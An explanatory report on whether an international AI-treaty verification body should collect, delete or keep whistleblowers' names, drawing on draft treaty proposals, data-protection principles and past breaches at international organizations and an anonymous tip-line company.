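# Whether an International AI Verification Body Should Keep Whistleblowers' Identities

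## What a verification body would learn about its sources

An AI verification body is a proposed international organization that would check whether governments and companies comply with an agreement on artificial intelligence. Neither the body nor the agreement exists yet, but researchers have drafted fairly detailed plans, including a channel through which people inside AI companies and state projects could report violations. A person who uses the channel (a source) would usually be an employee or contractor, and could lose their job or suffer much worse if the employer or the government found out.

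The body's files could endanger the whistleblowers it depends on. Intruders have broken into international organizations before, and a list of sources would be well worth stealing. No such body exists, so its founders would have no existing practice to defend or repair. They would have to decide whether to collect no names, collect names and later delete them, or keep them under special protection.

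### Why the proposals include a whistleblower channel

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules. One such rule might require a developer to test a powerful model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. The body would have to confirm that the large-scale computing a party declares is what the party claims it is, and that the party is not hiding any more.

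Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with international AI agreements. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Whistleblowers are appealing largely because they are available now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research first, but that a whistleblower program could be running in under a year. They call such programs "likely a key part" of verifying a treaty. There are also many potential whistleblowers. The papers introducing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, by Baker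 and colleagues' count, and those lists probably leave out data-center builders and suppliers' staff who might also notice a violation. A government that wanted to cheat would need many of these people to stay quiet. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, add that a country is less tempted to break an agreement if an insider is likely to report it.

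How well this would work is uncertain. A state could confine a violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation could reduce the number of people an AI project needs. Fewer insiders would mean fewer potential sources, each easier to find.

The fullest version of the channel is in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit large AI training runs, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification. Article X obliges that body to maintain reporting channels that are secure, confidential and "optionally anonymous". It forbids retaliation against sources and their families, voids non-disclosure agreements that would silence them, and commits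 the parties to offering them asylum or humanitarian protection. Unauthorized disclosure of a source's identity would violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues intend these clauses to fill a gap in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspection system, which has internal reporting channels but does not protect informants from their own governments. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

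### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reports

The draft's phrase "confidential, and, optionally anonymous" covers two different arrangements, which people often confuse.

An anonymous report is one whose recipient never learns who sent it. For example, a technician might mail an unsigned letter with a printout of a data center's power readings.

With a confidential report, the recipient knows the source's identity and promises not to reveal it. An engineer might give her name to a case officer who agrees to keep it out of everything that leaves the office. But under the definition in a United Nations teaching module, UNODC's *Whistle-blowing systems and protections*, the recipient will not disclose the name without consent "unless required by law". For a body founded by treaty, the treaty's rules on sharing information could be such a law.

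Pseudonymous contact lies between the two. The recipient can talk repeatedly with the same unnamed person, who confirms their identity as the earlier contact with a code or key that nobody else holds. A researcher might open a mailbox on the body's website, write down the random passphrase it generates, and use it to return a week later and answer questions. UNODC notes that some web channels already allow two-way anonymous communication, and the European Union's AI Office runs a reporting tool with an anonymous inbox.

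### What a single report leaves behind

A file can expose a source even if it leaves out the name. Identity data is any stored information that names a source or leads to one, and a report can create at least seven kinds: the name, contact details, network records, document metadata, the content of the report, payment records and visit logs. An invented case shows where each kind comes from.

Suppose Ines is an engineer at a data center whose operator has declared that its chips only run existing AI models. She notices that the chips in one hall have been training a new model for several weeks, at a scale the agreement forbids. (The draft by Scher and colleagues limits a single training run to 10^24 arithmetic operations.) One evening she opens the body's web form from home.

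The whistleblower enters her name and email address in the form. The web server also records the time and her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, and would do so even if she left every field blank.

She attaches a spreadsheet copied from the system that schedules work on the chips, along with a two-page memo. The spreadsheet's metadata lists her user name as its last editor, and the memo's metadata includes the name of the work laptop she wrote it on. Most people who send a file never look at its metadata.

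The content of a report may be the hardest part to strip of identifying details. Ines's memo mentions a conversation at which three colleagues were present, and only nine engineers can open the schedule she copied. Those nine are her anonymity set, the people whom someone trying to find her would consider possible senders. The conversation narrows that set to four at most. Reports made through other channels can also identify their sources. U4, an anti-corruption research center, warns that voice recognition can trace a hotline call and that handwriting analysis can reveal who wrote an anonymous letter.

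An analyst now emails Ines to ask which hall she means. Each message puts another copy of her address on the body's mail server. The analyst then invites her to the office, where a receptionist logs her name and the times she arrives and leaves. Ines comes alone and stays for two hours, so her entry stands out. Under one proposal from Baker and colleagues, all relevant employees would make regular visits of equal length, so that a source's entry would look like everyone else's.

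The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass all the information it receives, including Ines's file, to the United States and China for their own verification work, and the body may not "filter or withhold" any of it. The same article requires the body to protect sources' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but it has no rule for when these two duties conflict. They would conflict immediately if Ines worked in either country, because her government would be entitled to the file that accuses it. Her government could also block a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice), which needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council that at first consists of those two states. Ines could therefore be exposed without any intrusion, and the body could be certain of keeping her name out of the exchange only if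 it had never had it.

If the Council approves an inspection, the operator has to admit the inspectors within 24 hours and will wonder what prompted the visit. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that confidentiality rules usually protect the reporting channel but don't prevent the inspection itself from suggesting who reported, if only a few employees had the relevant information. They propose choosing some inspection targets at random, so that any inspection might have happened by chance. The draft agreement doesn't include this randomness, because a challenge inspection requires credible information about a violation. Satellites and intelligence agencies could also have supplied that information, which gives Ines some protection, though not much if the training run couldn't be detected from outside the building.

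The inspectors confirm the violation, and the body decides to pay Ines a reward. To send the money, its finance office needs her bank account details and creates a payment record with her legal name, the amount and the date. The bank keeps its own record. When the case closes, the body archives the file, and the nightly backup makes another copy.

By then her name is in the web form, the mail server, the visit log and the payment system. Deleting it from the web form would leave it in the other three, and a spreadsheet and a memo would still identify her without naming her.

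### Four choices about a name

A verification body would choose among four arrangements for keeping whistleblowers' names, and these differ greatly in what a thief could find.

The body could choose not to ask sources for their names. Its form would have no name field, and staff would advise sources not to sign their memos. Names would then enter the files only when sources volunteered them. But the body would still have the IP address and the spreadsheet's editor field, so it could hold a good deal of identity data unless it dealt with those separately.

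A second option is for the body to check a source's identity without recording it. A case officer could look at Ines's staff badge, confirm that she works where she says she does, and write only "employment confirmed" in the file. Someone who later copied the file would learn only that. But the officer would still remember her, and an intruder watching his screen during the check would also see the badge.

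The body could store the name for a set period and then delete it. That period might last until the inspectors report or until a reward payment has cleared. Deletion is effective only if it covers the backups, the mail server and any copies held elsewhere. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, two governments would already have copies of the name, and the body could not delete them.

Finally, the body could keep the name indefinitely. Organizations can end up doing this without deciding to, because nobody set a date for deletion. An intruder who broke in during the tenth year would then find the names of sources from all ten years.

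A promise of confidentiality is compatible with every arrangement except the first. An officer can stay silent about a name whether he wrote it down, deleted it or never recorded it, so a source who is told only "we will keep this confidential" does not know whether someone who broke into the body's files would find their name.

### What a name is for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, a principle called data minimization. The regulation for the EU's own institutions has the same wording, according to PANELFIT's *Data minimisation*. Another principle, storage limitation, forbids keeping the data for longer than the purpose requires. The European Commission also advises using anonymous data where possible.

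Whether the body needs a name thus depends on what it would do with one. Proposals and existing practice point to three uses.

The most ordinary reason to know a source's identity is to be able to ask follow-up questions. Ines's first report did not make clear which hall she meant, and without her answer the inspectors might have searched the wrong one. According to Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting*, the advantage of a confidential report is that the organization can go back to the source to clarify the circumstances, which it usually cannot do when a report is anonymous.

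A name also helps the body judge credibility, because an analyst can check whether the source was in a position to see what the report describes. Tip offices receive far more reports than they can use. Beri and Baker cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Mistakes would be serious for an AI body, because the draft agreement caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country and each one sends foreign inspectors into a sensitive site.

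If the body pays its sources, it also has to get the money to a particular person. Beri and Baker recommend giving sources a share of the resulting penalty, on the model of American financial regulators, who pay 10 to 30 percent. But many European countries do not pay whistleblowers, according to UNODC, and Scher and colleagues worry that in an international agreement the money could look like a payment to citizens for defecting.

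The danger that somebody will steal or disclose the name counts against all three. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers and found that between 17 and 20 of them suffered retaliation, with the record unclear in some cases. At least four received death threats. The sample comes from lists of famous cases, so it cannot give the rate for whistleblowers in general. Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity, so the figures mostly describe people whose employers knew who they were. A stolen list would identify every source on it to their employers at once, including people whose cases had closed years earlier.

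## What breaches of international organizations have exposed

Since 2012, intruders have broken into the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Anti-Doping Agency, the Red Cross, the International Criminal Court, the European Commission and several parts of the United Nations. No public account shows that they took a list of confidential sources, but they did take other lists of people. These cases give a fair idea of where organizations keep such lists and how long after a theft the people on them find out. Some also show how long the intruder was inside the system before being removed, known as the dwell time.

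### Records that had outlived their use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is probably the existing organization most similar to an AI verification body. On November 25, 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo posted contact details for more than 100 experts who worked with the agency, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The group urged the experts to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear program. It also threatened to publish their whereabouts, as the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis reported in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012).

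The details came from an old server that the agency had shut down but, according to Lewis, never wiped. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said the intrusion happened several months before the posting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*. The agency did not explain how the group got in. The press reports do not make clear whether the server was still running at the time, or whether the agency warned the experts before their addresses appeared online.

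A computer that has been switched off still holds its data. The IAEA presumably had no further use for this one, so keeping the data carried a risk and brought no benefit. A verification body could take the same risk if it replaced its case-management system and stored the old disks without erasing the closed cases.

Lewis also looked up the people on the list, none of whom he recognized, and concluded that they worked with a unit that maintains atomic and molecular data for fusion research. As far as he could tell, they had nothing to do with inspections. Someone who stole a verification body's contact list could look up the people on it in the same way. If the addresses belonged mostly to engineers at AI companies, the thief could guess that many of them were sources, even if the file wasn't labeled.

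The damage to the IAEA seems to have been limited. Amano was confident that the hackers had not stolen information from inspections, but said the agency did not know everything about the incident. Parastoo then posted documents and satellite images that it said came from a newer server. Nobody could immediately verify this claim, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*, and the nuclear expert Mark Hibbs saw no obvious sign that the images were confidential.

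Data can also remain after it is no longer needed, in a place where nobody meant to store it. In March 2026, intruders entered an Amazon cloud account where the European Commission hosts public websites for itself and other EU bodies. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, traced the breach to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal software updates. On March 19 the intruders obtained a key to the account, a string of characters that programs use as a password. They then created a second key under an existing user to avoid detection. The Commission's monitoring staff received the first alerts on March 24, and the Commission disabled the keys the next day, about six days after the intruders obtained the first one.

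The intruders had enough time to copy about 340 gigabytes of data. On March 28 ShinyHunters, a group that extorts money over stolen data, published all of it. The data included names, usernames and email addresses, and related to the websites of up to 71 clients, 42 within the European Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies.

The set also included at least 51,992 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notifications with little or no content, but CERT-EU warned about "bounce-back" notifications. When a user sends a message to one of the websites, the system may reply automatically, and the reply can include the user's text. A copy of the reply stays in the outgoing mail, so the text can remain there even after the incoming message is deleted.

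Suppose Ines, the data-center engineer, had sent her report through a system like this. Even if a conscientious case officer had deleted her submission when the case closed, her account of the conversation with three colleagues might have remained in a folder of routine notifications that the officer probably didn't know existed.

The Commission disclosed the breach on March 27 and began meeting with affected clients on March 31, a week after the first alerts. Those clients were institutions, and CERT-EU gives no date on which anyone told the individuals whose names and messages were in the files.

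### Bought passwords and office records

Some intrusions take little skill. In 2021 hackers entered the UN's network with a staff member's username and password, which criminals had offered for sale online. They were active from early April until at least early August. The UN confirmed the breach in September, after Bloomberg reported it. UN officials had told Resecurity, the security firm that alerted the UN, that the hackers took only screenshots, but Resecurity said the hackers took data.

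The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) learned from an outside warning in March 2024 that extortionists had stolen some of its human resources and procurement records. About three weeks later, it published a statement that did not explain how the extortionists had got in.

An organization may well protect its personnel and purchasing files less than a list of witnesses because they seem less sensitive. But if a verification body paid Ines a reward through its ordinary finance system, her name would appear among the invoices for cleaning and office furniture, and a thief could find it there without access to the case files.

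### Registers that an organization cannot do without

The largest of these thefts was from the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency. In May 2026 intruders entered the application people in Gaza use to register for food and cash assistance. Antoniuk reports in *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* that they accessed names, identification numbers, phone numbers and location details, including neighborhoods, for about 600,000 households. WFP did not publicly identify the intruders or explain how they got in.

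The breach occurred on May 14, and WFP told the people affected on May 31, in a message on Telegram. *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), by the Palestinian digital rights organization 7amleh, contrasts those seventeen days with the 72 hours that many regard as the standard for notification. It also cites reports that WFP staff had flagged the vulnerability beforehand. An internal audit (WFP, 2023) had already found weaknesses "across a range of areas" that left aid recipients' personal data open to breaches. WFP's partner organizations were handling that data in WFP's own system, local databases, spreadsheets and paper records, so WFP could not have secured all of it by securing one application.

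WFP could not simply have declined to collect names, because it has to know which households it is feeding and designed its registration portal partly to prevent people from registering twice. 7amleh wants WFP to collect identification numbers and locations only where it needs them to deliver assistance, but even 7amleh does not ask for anonymous registration. Collecting less would make the register less dangerous to lose, though it would still identify people.

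The Red Cross keeps names because it cannot search for missing people without them. On January 18, 2022, it discovered that intruders had reached the data of more than 515,000 people, many of them in a program that reunites families separated by war, disaster or migration. The intruders had entered 70 days earlier, on November 9, 2021, through a flaw in login software that the Red Cross had not yet patched. The Red Cross announced the breach on January 19, but reaching the people affected took longer because some lived in remote places and staff had to tell them in person.

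An AI verification body has more freedom here. It mainly needs to learn from Ines that the chips in a particular hall are training a new model, and inspectors can check that without knowing who she is. But it also has more to lose if people stop trusting it. A hungry family in Gaza has little choice about registering, as 7amleh points out, and will probably have to register again after a breach, whereas an engineer who hears that the body's files have been breached can keep quiet.

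7amleh raises another danger that better security would not remove. Since 2025 Israel has demanded that humanitarian organizations hand over personal data on people connected to their work as a condition of operating. Médecins Sans Frontières and Oxfam refused, and the requirement has gone to court. A government that wants a list of names may demand it before trying to steal it. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the two leading governments would be entitled to the body's information anyway.

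### Organizations that investigate governments

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) resembles an AI verification body more than aid agencies do, because it relied on insiders to expose a state-run doping program. Aid agencies collect names for reasons that have little to do with accusing anyone.

Yuliya Stepanova, a Russian 800-meter runner, was one of those insiders. She and her husband, a former anti-doping official, described the Russian doping system in a German television documentary in 2014. She had therefore been publicly known as a whistleblower for well over a year when somebody obtained her password and entered her account in ADAMS, WADA's database. On August 13, 2016, WADA (2016) announced that it had noticed the entry through routine monitoring, locked the account immediately and notified her. It found no sign that anyone had accessed other athletes' accounts, but did not say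 how long the intruder had had access to hers.

The intruder already knew who Stepanova was, but her ADAMS account could have revealed where she was living in hiding in the United States. Athletes use ADAMS to record where drug testers can find them for an hour each day. It held the locations of nearly 30,000 athletes, according to US prosecutors in *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania). DW's *Hackers target doping whistleblower Stepanova* (2016) reports that the account probably listed her whereabouts, but that WADA did not say what the intruder had looked at.

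The Sports Integrity Initiative went further, reporting that the couple had been forced to move after hackers entered both her email and her ADAMS account, revealing their location. If that is right, the theft did harm, though the location could have come from her email rather than from ADAMS.

If a source has already gone public, leaking their current address can be more dangerous than leaking their name. This would matter to an AI verification body because the draft treaty commits its parties to offering sources asylum or humanitarian protection, and somebody would have to know where the relocated sources live. If the body kept those addresses, they would be the most sensitive data it held about sources whose names were already public.

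In 2018 the United States charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a hacking campaign against WADA and other organizations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes how some of the group traveled to Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics and targeted Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used. They captured an Olympic official's login and used it to access medical information in an ADAMS account. The wider database was not compromised. The group eventually published private or medical information on about 250 athletes, taken from several organizations.

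The department's announcement does not mention Stepanova's account, so it does not establish who broke into it. Circumstantial evidence links the GRU group to the breach. WADA's statement about her warned users of two web addresses that imitated its own, and the indictment attributes both to the group. But WADA did not say that her password was stolen through either address, and the charges against the officers have not been tested in court.

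According to the indictment, unknown computers began scanning WADA's network for weak points on July 18, 2016, the same day an investigator appointed by WADA published a report on Russia's manipulation of drug tests. The timing suggests a connection, and an AI verification body might expect similar probing whenever it published a finding against a powerful country.

The same campaign also targeted an organization that verifies an arms treaty. In April 2018 four of the charged officers traveled to The Hague on diplomatic passports to break into the Wi-Fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They left their equipment in the trunk of a rental car parked next to the building. Dutch military intelligence interrupted the operation. The officers had also planned to go to a Swiss laboratory that was analyzing samples for the OPCW, including the nerve agent that British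 authorities had connected to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. Although the attempted breach failed, it is perhaps the closest parallel to the threat an AI verification body would face, because a state under suspicion was targeting the inspectors.

In 2019, intruders used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into networks at the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN detected the activity in August and traced its start to July. An internal report, described in PBS's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered sophisticated hack*, listed 42 compromised servers and another 25 suspicious ones. Three of the compromised servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which collects testimony about abuses by governments. The intruders also got into the accounts of domain administrators, who by default can open every user account in their part of the network. Even if a verification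 body let only three case officers open its file of whistleblowers' names, an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to open it too.

The intruders had cleared the logs that would have recorded what they took, so the UN could not establish what it was. The human rights office nonetheless said that nothing confidential had been compromised. It may have had other evidence for this, but it also had a reason to reassure people who might otherwise stop reporting abuses to it.

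In late September, most staff received only an email about "infrastructure maintenance work", the head of the UN's staff council recalled in Inquirer's *Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack* (2020). They learned of the intrusion in January 2020, about five months after the UN detected it, and only because somebody had leaked the report to journalists.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has released even less about its breach. The court tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offenses, and its files include data on protected witnesses. It detected an intrusion in mid-September 2023 and announced it within days. A month later, ICC (2023) called the attack espionage and said the court was preparing for possible risks to victims and witnesses, but could not say who was responsible. CCDCOE's *ICC data breach (2023)*, an entry in a legal database on cyber operations, records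 that it was still unclear what method was used and whether any data had left the court. Unnamed people alleged that highly sensitive documents had leaked.

The court promised to contact people directly if it found evidence that intruders had compromised their data. A witness who heard nothing therefore could not tell whether their data was safe or the court had been unable to find out. Another attack followed in 2025. The court said it had quickly discovered and contained the attack, but did not comment on the motive or whether the intruders had reached sensitive information, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new 'sophisticated' attack*.

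Besides hacking, the court faced a risk of infiltration. In 2022 Dutch intelligence detained an alleged Russian military intelligence officer who had used a false Brazilian identity to try to join the court as an intern. If he had succeeded, he might have been able to read some files with a legitimate login.

### The ten incidents compared

| Incident | Way in | Dwell time | Personal data exposed | When those affected were told |
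|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 2012 | Undisclosed; data came from an old server | Undisclosed | Contact details of more than 100 experts | Public acknowledgment two days after hackers posted the details, months after the theft |
| WADA, 2016 | Stolen passwords | Undisclosed | Athletes' medical data; possibly Stepanova's location | Stepanova when WADA locked her account; timing for others unclear |
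| UN in Geneva and Vienna, 2019 | Flaw in SharePoint | July to August | Unknown, because the intruders cleared the logs | About five months after detection, through a leak to the press |
| UN, 2021 | Login bought from criminals | April to at least August | Disputed | Public confirmation in September, after a press report |
| Red Cross, 2022 | Unpatched login software | 70 days | Names, locations and contact details; more than 515,000 people | Public announcement one day after discovery; some individuals much later |
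| ICC, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Public announcement within days; no known notice to individuals |
| UNDP, 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Personnel and procurement records | Public statement about three weeks after the warning |
| ICC, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Public announcement about a week after detection; no known notice to individuals |
| European Commission, 2026 | Tampered security scanner | About six days | Names, usernames, email addresses, possibly users' messages | Public announcement three days after the first alerts; client institutions from day seven |
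| WFP, 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Names, ID numbers, phone numbers and locations; about 600,000 households | 17 days after the breach |

In the four breaches where the length is known, intruders went undetected for between six days and about four months. These cases may not be typical, because an organization that catches an intruder quickly has good reason to publish the dates, and one that has lost its logs may not know them.

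### How far the cases apply to confidential sources

None of the ten breaches is a confirmed theft of confidential sources' names. One involved a whistleblower, Stepanova, whose name was already public. In three others (the UN in 2019 and both attacks on the ICC), the organization held information about witnesses or victims of abuse, and outsiders cannot tell whether the intruders reached it. The theft of tips from P3 Global Intel, a company that runs tip lines, is much closer to what a verification body would fear, but P3 is not an international organization.

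The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no list of sources has been stolen. Criminals tend to publish what they steal, or threaten to, because they want money. An intelligence service that stole such a list would have good reason to use it quietly. The organization might not notice the theft, or might keep it secret to avoid frightening off future sources. Thefts of this kind would therefore be the least likely to become public, though that is no evidence that any have happened.

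State involvement is also hard to establish. Only the WADA case has led to public charges against officers of a state. The ICC called the 2023 attack espionage, and Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the UN's internal report, thought the 2019 intrusion was espionage too, but neither organization named a country. Signs of an attacker's skill can be ambiguous too. A UN official took the cleared logs in Geneva as evidence of a very capable attacker, possibly a state. Williams argued that the best intruders edit logs and leave them in place, so clearing them suggested a less skilled attacker.

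Criminals seem to have been behind the thefts from UNDP and the Commission. In the remaining cases, the only attacker identified is Parastoo, a group whose members are unknown. So the list does not show that states routinely break into international organizations. But an organization can lose personal data even to people with far fewer resources than a state, which is worrying for a body whose likely opponents would include some of the world's most capable intelligence services.

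Some evidence supports keeping names under special protection. In each of three breaches, intruders got into one part of an organization's systems but apparently not others. According to the organizations themselves or to prosecutors, the intruders did not reach the IAEA's inspection data, most of WADA's database or the Commission's internal systems. A small system built only for sources, with its own administrators, might therefore be more secure than the sprawling networks in Geneva and Vienna. It is hard to judge from these cases how much more secure it would be, because the intruders may not have tried very hard to reach the other parts, and in two of the three cases the assurance comes from the organization that was breached.

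### Why the list gives no yearly rate

The ten incidents in the fifteen calendar years from 2012 to 2026 don't give a reliable estimate of how likely a body like this is to suffer a breach in any one year, because the answer depends almost entirely on which organizations one counts.

The ten incidents hit eight organizations, counting UNDP and WFP separately from the rest of the UN. Over fifteen years, that is ten incidents in 120 organization-years, or about 8 percent a year. This overstates the risk for organizations in general, because the list includes only organizations that were breached. Across 300 international organizations, most with no known breach, the same ten incidents would give a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. But this larger group is a poor comparison for a verification body, which would hold secrets that states want badly. Nobody has defined a group of similar organizations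 and searched all of their histories.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. The Commission had another incident a few months before March 2026 that may have exposed staff details, according to Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). When the ICC thanked other international organizations for their support in 2023, it said that a number of them had suffered similar attacks, but didn't name them. The public learned of the 2019 intrusion at the UN only because of a leak, and UNDP learned of its own from someone outside the organization. Victims have presumably kept other incidents secret or never noticed them.

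The total also depends on what counts as a breach. The theft of one athlete's password and the theft of data on 600,000 households each count as one breach, and the attempt on the OPCW is not counted.

Six of the ten incidents date from 2022 or later, which could mean that attacks have become more common or that more of them are disclosed. A regulation adopted in December 2023 requires EU institutions to report significant incidents to CERT-EU within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, and CERT-EU published its detailed account of the Commission breach within that framework. The IAEA was under no such rule in 2012, and most of what outsiders know about that year's theft comes from the hackers' own posts and a few days of press reports.

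## How tip lines and their staff have exposed sources

In 2025 and 2026, intruders copied millions of supposedly anonymous tips from an American company. Nobody has confirmed a theft of confidential sources' names from an international organization. Other people have lost their anonymity, or nearly lost it, without any hacking. A chief executive tried to identify the author of a letter, a UN office told a government which activists were coming to its meetings, and a regulator's lawyer accidentally revealed a source's identity. Better security would have helped in only some of these cases.

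### Theft from an anonymous tip line

P3 Global Intel, a Texas company, makes software that collects tips for police forces, the US military, about 30,000 schools and many Crime Stoppers programs, which pass tips from the public to the police. Its sales material promised clients that "each tipster's identity will remain anonymous at all times," according to Straight Arrow News' *Millions of 'anonymous' crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*.

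In March 2026, hackers calling themselves Internet Yiff Machine gave Straight Arrow News and DDoSecrets, a nonprofit that archives leaks, more than 8.3 million records from P3. The records, dated from February 1987 to November 2025, included tips, chats between tipsters and the people handling their tips, account details and customer support requests.

In a note with the data, the hackers expressed hostility to the police and urged people not to do police work for them. They had approached journalists and demanded no known ransom, so the school security expert Doug Levin called the theft "classic hacktivism" in Langreo and Prothero's *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App Could Have Exposed Sensitive* (2026). By June, however, American media were reporting that somebody had put tipsters' contact details up for sale, according to Ghobrial's *Crime Stoppers cyber breach may identify anonymous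 tipsters on dark web* (2026). A sale could give those details to people who want to identify a source, even if the thieves had no such interest. The law professor Mailyn Fidler told Ghobrial that some tips concerned the Sinaloa Cartel, which would want to know who had sent them.

Journalists have checked only some of the hackers' claims about the breach. The hackers said they had exploited several security flaws and that P3 had not encrypted its data despite assuring clients that it had, according to TechRepublic's *Millions of Anonymous Student and Crime Tips Exposed in Major Data Breach* (2026). Straight Arrow News found tip numbers and passwords in plain text, which supports the claim about encryption. Its reporters also contacted several people who appeared in the data as tipsters, and one man confirmed that he had sent a 2023 tip to police in California. That is good evidence that the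 data was real, but it doesn't show that all 8.3 million tips are authentic.

P3's parent company, Navigate360, confirmed the theft seven months later. In a notice dated October 23, Navigate360 (2026) said that an intruder had copied data between November 21, 2025 and March 5, 2026. It said it had noticed suspicious activity around March 18, which was about two weeks after the copying ended and around the time the first press reports appeared. Navigate360 did not say how many records or people were affected, so the figure of 8.3 million still comes from the journalists who received the data.

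The notice also left out how the intruder got in. EconoTimes' *Navigate360 Breach Involved 8.3 Million Records Across U.S., Canada* (2026) describes a timeline by the Toronto Crime Stoppers program. According to that timeline, Navigate360 had told Crime Stoppers programs in March that the intruder used login details stolen from a customer's account. If this account is right, the platform probably had a further weakness, as the hackers claimed, because one customer's login should not give access to every other customer's tips.

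### How names got into the tips

Toronto Crime Stoppers does not ask tipsters for their names, and Canadian Crime Stoppers' *Submit A Tip* tells people to leave out details that might identify them. Many people included such details anyway, often to explain how they came to witness something.

Navigate360 found 14,973 names in the 176,859 stolen Toronto tips, but could not determine whether the names belonged to tipsters or to people they had mentioned. CBC News reported that at least half of about 1.5 million exposed Canadian tips contained personal information, which could also include information about the accused. Nobody has published a reliable count of the tipsters identifiable from the files.

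Staff at the Toronto program removed identifying details from each tip before sending it to investigators, but the original stayed on P3's servers. *More than 176K tips leaked in data breach* (Aguilar, 2026) reports a statement in which the program's chair, Sean Sportun, acknowledged that the thieves took some of these originals. The editing therefore protected tipsters from careless or hostile investigators, but not from anyone who broke into P3.

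A verification body could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its staff cut her conversation with three colleagues from the memo that Ines, the data-center engineer, sent them, and then passed the memo to the inspectors. If the intake system kept the full version, an intruder would get the conversation. The body could destroy the original once it had an edited copy, but it would then lose evidence it might want if the operator disputed the finding.

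Recipients can also push sources to identify themselves. In a 2020 exchange in the stolen data, a woman enlisting in the US Army reported that a recruiter had sexually assaulted her, and asked to remain anonymous. A military official replied that an investigation would be nearly impossible without more identifying information. The official may have been right about that case, but if a verification body's analysts answered reports the same way, its files would fill with names even if the reporting form had no field for them.

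Paying rewards created more data that could identify tipsters. The stolen chats included instructions for collecting cash rewards, and the exposed details sometimes included bank information connected to a reward, according to IntelFusions' *Toronto Crime Stoppers halts tips after vendor breach* (2026), which summarizes a report by the security company Malwarebytes.

Better security could have reduced the damage considerably. If P3 had isolated each customer's tips, one stolen login would have exposed only one program. If it had encrypted the tips with keys that only the receiving program held, a thief who copied the servers couldn't have read them. Neither measure would have protected tips from someone who stole the login of a person entitled to read them. Removing identifying details from the stored originals would have protected sources from any later intruder, except those whose tips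 staff had not yet processed.

### Warnings to clients and tipsters

P3's customers struggled to learn what data had been stolen. Navigate360 told Toronto Crime Stoppers in April that the thieves had not taken Toronto's data. In June it said they had, but did not say what the data contained. By late October the program still had not seen the text of the stolen tips. Satter (2026) reports in *Safety Company Acknowledges Hack 7 Months After Breach* that officials in Nevada and Canada also complained of receiving only partial information despite repeated requests.

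US senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks wrote to Navigate360 and its owners on April 24 (Senator Hassan's office, 2026). They asked the company seven questions and requested answers by May 8. The questions included whether tips were fully anonymous or the company stored personal information with them, how many employees could see that information, and whether the company had ever given any of it to law enforcement or a court. The senators also wrote that the hackers had released the data online, although in March Straight Arrow News had seen no sign that the hackers planned to make it public.

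Warning the tipsters was even harder. Nevada uses P3's software for SafeVoice, a reporting system for schools. Officials there said that SafeVoice's anonymous design limited their ability to contact the people affected, according to EconoTimes' *Nevada Says Navigate360 Breach Hit About 10% of SafeVoice Tips* (2026). This is a drawback of not collecting names, and a verification body would have it too. Ines would need the warning much less, though, if nothing in the stolen file led to her. Some P3 tipsters were in the worst position, because a thief could identify them from what they had typed but the program had no way to reach them.

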